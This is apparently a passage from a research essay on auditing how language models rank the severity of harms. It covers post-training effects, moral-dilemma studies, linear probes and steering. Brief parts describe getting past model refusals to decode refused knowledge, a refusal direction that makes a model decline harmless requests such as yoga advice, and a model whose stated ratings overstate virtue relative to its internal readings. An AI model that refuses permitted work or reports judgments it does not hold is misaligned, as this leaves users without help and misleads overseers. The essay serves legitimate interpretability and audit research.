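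This training teaches a model something about degrees of harm, but probably not enough to produce a sound ordering. The safety score is 0 for "severe or definitive violations", so an obvious but fairly mild violation can score the same as a catastrophic one. The score also measures compliance with the rules for one category, so a 0.5 for privacy and a 0.5 for hate speech don't necessarily represent equal harm.

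The results measure the severity of what the models produced, and a model can write milder replies without ranking harms any differently. OpenAI could test whether the rankings differ by running a severity audit on the two matched versions. If binary labels make a model treat unsafe harms as closer in severity, the version trained to refuse should show this effect more strongly. Because both versions had safety training, the audit couldn't show what safety training does overall.

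### What changes at each stage of training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Preference optimisation often follows, using pairs of replies in which people or another model marked one as better. Researchers have tracked how a model's opinions change over these stages, but not how its ranking of harms changes.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tested them repeatedly during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 38 percentage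 points. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, it rose by one point, while the probability of a supportive reply rose by 15. These shifts matched the datasets, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed much less. Many of the changes were around 10 points or less, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the drift as minimal is a little too strong. They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the better and worse replies tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style, so the model learns little about which position to take.

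In one test, researchers created 9,453 prompts, each with two replies that took opposite positions. When the researchers marked the replies supporting immigration as better, a common training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifted the model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, still changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

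Two more studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning matters most. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released models on safety tests. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 1B favoured the more stereotyped of two sentences. It did so 59.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% after reinforcement learning, and the rate for each category of stereotype changed by no more than about four points. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, so there was little reason to expect it to affect stereotypes.

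An auditor looking for distortion should therefore examine the model right after fine-tuning as well as at the end of training. Preference optimisation may still distort a severity scale, because in safety data the better reply often refuses and the worse one complies. That contrast is much sharper than the one between two similar opinions about immigration.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the training data and the training method in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models in five ways, using either fine-tuning alone or fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form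 of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and training favours those that score above the others.

All five training paths amplified the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the model gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions covered in training. On other questions, the model favored the same group's answers, but less strongly. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO and strongest when it used fine-tuning alone or ended with DPO. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced amplification considerably.

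A preference was also easier to create than to remove. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data returned any of the Llama models to neutral, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started. A strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to neutral. On some training paths with GRPO, no mixture of examples restored balance.

If severity behaves the same way, uneven coverage of harms could have a larger effect than the developer intended, and adding a balanced set of examples later might not undo it. But it may well not behave the same way, because Liu and colleagues trained their models on direct answers to the kind of question they later asked, while safety data seldom compares harms directly. Their data also always favoured one answer or the other, whereas developers can mark both a slur and a fraud as wrong in safety data.

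### Can CORDA show that safety training makes models rigid?

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, argue that safety training leaves models with a rigid aversion to harm. They gave ten post-trained models 90 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They sometimes included an ordered list of moral rules, such as minimising harm first to humans, then to animals, then to robots. Without such instructions, nine of the ten models scored highest on a list that puts avoiding direct physical harm above reducing total harm.

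The models also resisted instructions to do direct harm. All ten pulled a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge, nine of the ten mostly did nothing, even when explicitly told to minimise the number of people harmed. They complied even less when following the instructions meant throwing a passenger out of a lifeboat or killing a patient for organs. Singh and colleagues conclude that safety training taught models which outputs get low scores, and that this learning overrides their instructions.

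The experiment shows a strong pattern but can't show its cause, because it included no base models and no model trained without safety data. The researchers note that people are also much more willing to pull the lever than to push the man, so the models could have learned the distinction from human text before any safety training. The one model that didn't favour the rule against direct harm, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also had safety training.

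Singh and colleagues also score a refusal as a choice of the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody acts, so a model that won't discuss a dilemma looks like one that prefers inaction. GPT-OSS 20B refused 19% of prompts, and 29% of the medical ones, so its results mix refusals with preferences for inaction. The other nine models refused less than 2.6% of the time, too rarely to explain the overall pattern. The finding about the nine models also compares scores on different lists of rules, although Singh and colleagues warn that such scores aren't comparable because the lists contain different numbers and kinds of rules. The contrast between the lever and the bridge is better evidence, because the same instruction applies in both cases.

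An earlier experiment was better designed to find the cause. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they compared a pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with a version fine-tuned as a chatbot and with Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission bias and a strong bias toward one answer when choosing between "yes" and "no".

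The pretrained version's lack of bias is weak evidence on its own, because a model that answers almost at random would also show little bias. Centaur is stronger evidence because it was trained to answer this sort of question and still lacked the biases, so chatbot training is a likely cause. But that training includes much more than safety data, and the bias could come from examples that teach a model to be polite or cautious about advice in general.

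### Getting a base model to answer

Base models give unreliable answers to paired comparisons. Liu and colleagues did not score their three base models because each picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared only post-trained versions of OLMo for a similar reason.

Even if a base model answers, its scale may cover only a narrow range, which is a serious problem for linking. Suppose the base model's anchors are at 0, 0.1 and 0.15, and the later model's are at 0, 3 and 4.5. Linking then multiplies the base model's values by 30, so an error of 0.05 in a harm's old value becomes an error of 1.5 in its predicted new one, which is larger than the slur's shift in the example above.

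Reading the answer-token probabilities can help, because a model that always picks the first option may still give it a higher probability for some harms than for others. Suppose the log-odds of the first option are 3 when the slur comes first and 2 when fraud does. The model picks the first option both times, with probabilities of 95% and 88%. If the preference for the first position adds the same amount to the log-odds both times, subtraction cancels it, and the log-odds in favour of the slur are (3 − 2)/2, or 0.5. Liu and colleagues recorded only the most likely option, so their result doesn't rule out an ordering that shows up only in the probabilities. An auditor can also show the base model what kind of answer to give by starting each prompt with a few solved comparisons on another subject, such as which of two cities is larger.

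The prompt format can change the result. Chat models take messages wrapped in special markers, while base models continue plain text. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured the gap between a model's moral judgment and its choice of action, and tested the fine-tuned version of OLMo-3 in both formats. The gap was −0.019 in plain text and +0.033 in the chat format, so changing the format reversed its sign. An auditor should test the post-trained model in both formats. If the format shifts a slur's place in the severity ranking as much as training seems to, comparing the model with its base version can't show whether training caused the shift.

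### Refusals

The later model is likely to refuse most often on the harms that safety training targets, which are the ones an auditor most wants to check. If it refuses to compare slurs with anything except other slurs, the auditor can't tell whether slurs moved relative to other harms. If it refuses only some comparisons, the scales from before and after training are fitted to different pairs, so a harm's fitted value can shift even if every remaining choice stayed the same.

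The auditor can remove this second problem by fitting both scales only to pairs that both versions answered. Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens recovers some of the missing pairs, but these readings are doubtful when the two labels together have very little probability. Comparing the labels' combined probability for each harm before and after training shows whether an apparent shift coincides with a change in how likely the model is to answer.

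### A control model without the safety data

Even a perfect comparison between a base model and an assistant would measure only the combined effect of post-training. The assistant also learned to follow instructions, keep to a format and adopt a certain tone, and any of these could change how it ranks harms. To isolate the effect of safety training, the auditor needs a control model that starts from the same base and goes through the same post-training, but with ordinary examples in place of the safety data so that both models train for equally long.

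Comparing these two models also avoids much of the trouble with base models, because both can answer questions in the chat format. In the earlier example, the slur scored 2.7 with the safety-trained model. If it scored 1.6 with the control once the scales were linked, the safety data would account for most of the shift, whereas a score of 2.6 would mean the cause was elsewhere in post-training. The auditor should train each version several times with different random seeds, since even two runs on identical data will differ somewhat.

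Leaving out the safety data may not remove its influence. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Liu and colleagues found one way a trait can survive. They trained smaller models on politically slanted models' answers to 5,000 maths, general knowledge or common-sense questions, and the smaller models picked up the slant even though none of the questions asked for an opinion. Much ordinary training data now comes from other assistants, so a control model could inherit a severity ordering from an assistant that had safety training. The auditor should check where the ordinary data came from and measure how often the control refuses harmful requests, because a control that refuses nearly as often as the full model is a poor basis for comparison.

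A more precise test would leave out one category of safety data at a time. If hate-speech data pushed the slur above fraud, a model trained without that data should put the slur back near 1.5 and leave fraud at 2.1. Training models with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the hate-speech data would show whether the slur rises steadily with the amount. These tests need access to the training data and enough computing power for many runs, which the developer of a large commercial model has and an outside auditor usually doesn't. Outsiders could run them on a small open model, though the results might not hold for larger ones.

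## Readings of the model's internal activations

Suppose a model ranks insurance fraud as much less severe than people do. Its activations may contain only a weak signal of harm when it processes the fraud, or they may contain a strong signal that its answer doesn't reflect. The model would make the same choices either way, so the auditor can't tell which is true from any number of paired comparisons. This also complicates the test for distortion, because safety training could change a model's answers about a harm without changing how it represents the harm internally.

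### Putting a probe's reading and an answer on one scale

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The auditor trains the probe's weights on texts with a known property, such as requests known to be harmful or harmless, and then uses the probe to score new texts. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a text's activations lie along that direction. Probing requires access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

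A probe's score and a rating from 1 to 6 have different units, so the auditor needs anchor texts to compare them. Suppose texts about trivial harms have an average probe score of −2 and an average rating of 1.5, while texts about grave harms have an average probe score of 6 and an average rating of 5.5. The auditor rescales both measures so that the trivial average is 0 and the grave average is 1. A fraud with a probe score of 4 is then at (4 + 2)/8, or 0.75. If the model rates it 2.5, the rating is at (2.5 − 1.5)/4, or 0.25. This gap suggests that the model represents more harm than its rating indicates.

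Comparing the two readings cannot detect a bias that also affects the anchors, and linking two severity scales has the same limitation. If the model lowered all its harm ratings by the same proportion, the two readings would still match.

### Motives in Gemma 4 12B

The most thorough comparison of this kind concerns motives rather than harms. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a scenario in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Depending on the condition, Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. In each condition, the model answered as 200 simulated people, rating its agreement with 12 statements about Bauer's motives, three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

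The model rated Bauer's intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than real respondents did on the six-point scale. When he reported the fraud, it also rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher. Four Claude models showed the same pattern.

To train the probes, Wu and Shi wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the sentence that gave the person's motive. Three volunteers identified the intended motive in 98% of their judgments. The researchers recorded Gemma's activations and its answer-token probabilities at the same point, just before each answer. On the shared scale, 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty and intent to harm as one pair of opposites, and concern for others and self-interest as the other.

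| Motive | Internal reading, told compliance office | Rating, told compliance office | Internal reading, told authorities | Rating, told authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings of duty and concern were well above the internal readings. Duty is the clearest case, because the model rated Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people explicitly described as acting from duty. For self-interest and intent to harm, the ratings were close to the internal readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice in Bauer and that its ratings reflect this.

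The evidence that the model doesn't understate malice is weaker than the evidence that it overstates virtue. Its ratings of intent to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 below the internal readings. The 95% intervals for these differences include zero, but each estimate is at the very bottom of its interval, which suggests that retraining the probe on resampled texts shifted its readings. The differences are roughly 0.3 or 0.4 points on the original scale and, if real, could account for a good part of the gap between the model's ratings and people's.

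A low reading also means little unless the probe can detect the motive when it is present. Adding a sentence about Bauer's wish to harm his colleague raised the internal readings to between 0.90 and 1.01 across the four conditions, and the ratings to between 0.52 and 1.02, so at least one rating was far below the internal reading. A subtler sentence, which gave Bauer a reason for resentment, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

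The self-interest probe did worse on this kind of test. A sentence about a rivalry for a job raised the rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a text only implies, and its low readings for Bauer are weak evidence that the model represents little self-interest there.

The model's answers also suggest that it attributes malice only when given a reason to. In a similar scenario, people named a malicious motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the condition, while the model did so in at most 1%. When the researchers gave the whistleblower a grudge, the model named a malicious motive in 55% to 93% of its answers.

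### What steering the model adds

A probe can pick up information that has no effect on the answer. Wu and Shi tested for an effect by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. The list was a fraction of the difference between the average activations for texts stating a motive and those for texts stating its opposite. Adding 88% of the difference for intent to harm raised the average rating to the human level.

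Wu and Shi steered duty in the opposite direction to lower its rating. At 80% of the difference, the model's rating was 0.26 points above people's, down from 0.37. It roughly matched theirs at 90% and was 0.80 points below at 100%. They see this contrast with malice as a sign that the two biases have different origins. But the model's rating of concern for others, which was also inflated, fell smoothly to the human level at 27%, so a smooth response can't be used to tell a weak internal signal from an inflated report.

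Steering towards malice also raised the self-interest ratings almost to the human level and increased the excess in concern for others. The researchers got these results by steering along the difference between averages. In an earlier test along the malice probe's own direction, moderate shifts barely changed the ratings, and large ones stopped the model from answering with a number. Activations related to a motive therefore affect the ratings, but the model may not use the exact signal that the probe picks up.

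Wu and Shi point out that the two biases need different remedies. A developer could correct an inflated report by calibrating the model's answers against human data. Doing the same for malice would only make the model report more than it represents.

### Why the base model didn't help

Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma to see whether post-training had widened the gap between what the model represents and what it reports. The base model's ratings covered too narrow a range to tell. Texts stating a motive and texts stating its opposite got average ratings only 0.45 to 0.50 points apart, compared with 2.32 to 2.71 for the post-trained model. A range this narrow magnifies errors on the shared scale, so any difference between the two versions could come from error instead of training. An auditor who links two severity scales faces the same problem when the range is narrow.

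The base model's internal readings for malice were no higher than the post-trained model's, so there is no sign that post-training removed a stronger signal. But only two of the base model's layers passed the researchers' checks for malice, and none passed the checks for self-interest or concern for others.

### Rankings a model declines to give

Probes might also fill the gaps that refusals leave in a severity scale. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that three small post-trained models often refuse, such as the average IQ in an occupation. After getting past the refusals, they trained probes to predict the models' answers, whether or not they were true, from activations recorded while the model processed a neutral sentence naming the occupation. For Gemma 2 9B, the predictions typically correlated at about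 0.7 with the model's answers.

The researchers then had the models compare randomly chosen pairs, asking, for example, which of two countries has more income inequality, and fitted Bradley-Terry scales to the choices. For IQ and the share of women in occupations, the scales for Gemma 2 9B had rank correlations above 0.7 with the probes' predictions. A probe trained on direct answers can thus recover much of a ranking from forced choices.

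These were two of the best results, and the researchers reported whichever layer gave the highest correlation, which favours layers that scored well by chance. A correlation also can't establish their conclusion that the models actively use the information. The direct answers and the choices could both depend on knowledge stored elsewhere, in which case changing the signal that the probe reads would affect neither.

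Probes trained on the base models often predicted the post-trained models' answers about as well as probes trained on the post-trained models themselves, especially for countries, but they did much worse for politicians and invented names. If a model refuses to compare slurs with other harms, an auditor could train a probe on the comparisons it does answer and use it to estimate where slurs would rank. The auditor could not check those estimates against the model's choices, because it would have made none involving slurs.

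### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe meant to measure harm could instead measure how close the model is to refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. In one example, the model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

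Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. They examined harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they were nearly at right angles.

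To test what the directions do, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction left the answer at "No". They infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. This is uncertain, because the refusal direction also produced a "No" in their example about making a bomb, so it may just make negative words more likely. Still, the two directions have opposite effects on the same answer, so they can't be the same signal.

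An auditor should therefore take severity readings at the end of the harm's description, before the refusal signal takes over. The finding also allows another explanation of Wu and Shi's result. They took their readings just before the answer, and a malice signal might have appeared earlier in the text and faded by then.

### Whether different harms share a direction

A single internal severity scale would be easiest to build if all harms shared one direction in the model's activations. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In nearly every layer, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the sum of the probes' squared weights. The probes were right 90% of the time on prompts like those in training, but only 65% on prompts from other datasets,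 where guessing would score 50%.

Shah and colleagues took the safe examples for every probe from the same collection of ordinary instructions. The shared direction may therefore reflect how the harmful prompts differ from that collection in style. The highest-scoring words for the weapons probe included "Halifax" and "spokesman".

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, however, tracked the directions for different kinds of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B and found that they were related but did not converge into one. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary of the work on refusal, reports that harmfulness directions can vary between categories, while refusal directions vary less. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe trained on violence measures fraud on the same scale.

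### Using one probe before and after training

A probe that works on several versions of a model would help an auditor compare them, especially when the base model can't answer paired comparisons reliably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process (stopping a program) and killing a person.

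Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

This makes it plausible to use the same probe before and after training, but it doesn't show that each harm kept its place in the ranking. AUC measures how well the probe separates unsafe prompts as a group from safe ones, so it could stay the same even if slurs moved up the ranking and fraud moved down.

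On a second set of prompts, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests and 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. They distinguished the two to some extent, but they responded partly to alarming wording. Their scores also didn't carry over between datasets. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in the second. Scores can't serve as a severity scale if they depend this much on which dataset the description of a harm came from.

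### What a graded severity probe would have to pass

Nearly all of these probes learn from two labels, such as harmful and harmless. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) does the same for six moral foundations, training each probe to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Such a probe's score may show how clearly a text belongs to one class rather than how severe the harm is. A blunt threat to shove someone could score higher than a discreetly worded plan to poison a reservoir, because the training labels don't indicate severity.

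Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closest to a graded probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted a value to each task and trained probes to predict the values. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 and 0.94, falling to 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers left whole topics out of training. Steering Gemma's activations towards one task and away from the other moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%.

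An auditor could train a probe to predict severity values instead of task values, but would need a long list of harms. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on 4,000 tasks. Jaipersaud and Creager's list has 22 items, and the model they studied has 5,120 activations per layer. With so many more activations than items, a probe could match almost any 22 values exactly, even random ones.

The auditor could also train the probe directly on choices, as *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) did with word pairs. The scores for two harms then replace the scale values in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the probe's weights to fit the choices. The auditor still has to check the choices themselves for cycles.

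A probe trained on a model's own choices about slurs learns to predict those choices, including any distortion in them, so it can't reveal whether the model's internal representation of their severity differs from its stated ranking. The auditor should instead train the probe on harms that the model and people rank alike, leave out slurs, and then compare the probe's readings for slurs with the model's choices.

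The probe should also rank harms within a category it wasn't trained on, and do so better than a text-only classifier. Distinguishing harms from harmless acts is too easy a test. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe on English prompts and tested it on Amharic ones. Its AUC was 0.977 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions but 0.561, close to chance, when they resembled harmful requests. Paired tests can also mislead. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrected a probe's accuracy at picking the reply a person preferred from 84.5% to about 61% after adding missing controls.

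A severity score read from a model's activations should change little when a harm is reworded and a lot when the outcome changes from a bruise to a death. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* tested a direction derived from phrases of refusal and compliance in nine small models. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected the reading about eight times as much as whether its content was harmful.

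The score should also depend only on severity. *Value Entanglement* derived a moral direction from good and bad acts, and positions along it correlated with human ratings of 464 scenarios. But in most of the models, that direction overlapped with the directions for grammar and price. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. An auditor should check that adding spelling mistakes to the description of a theft, or mentioning a cheaper watch in the background, doesn't raise the theft's severity score.

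If the probe passes these tests, the auditor can steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether its choices between harms change as predicted. To compare two versions of a model, the auditor should apply the same probe to both and use anchor harms to put the readings on a common scale, then repeat the comparison with a separate probe trained on each version. If a slur's severity reading rises between versions with the shared probe but not with the separate probes, the activations may have rotated without changing how severe the model represents the slur to be.
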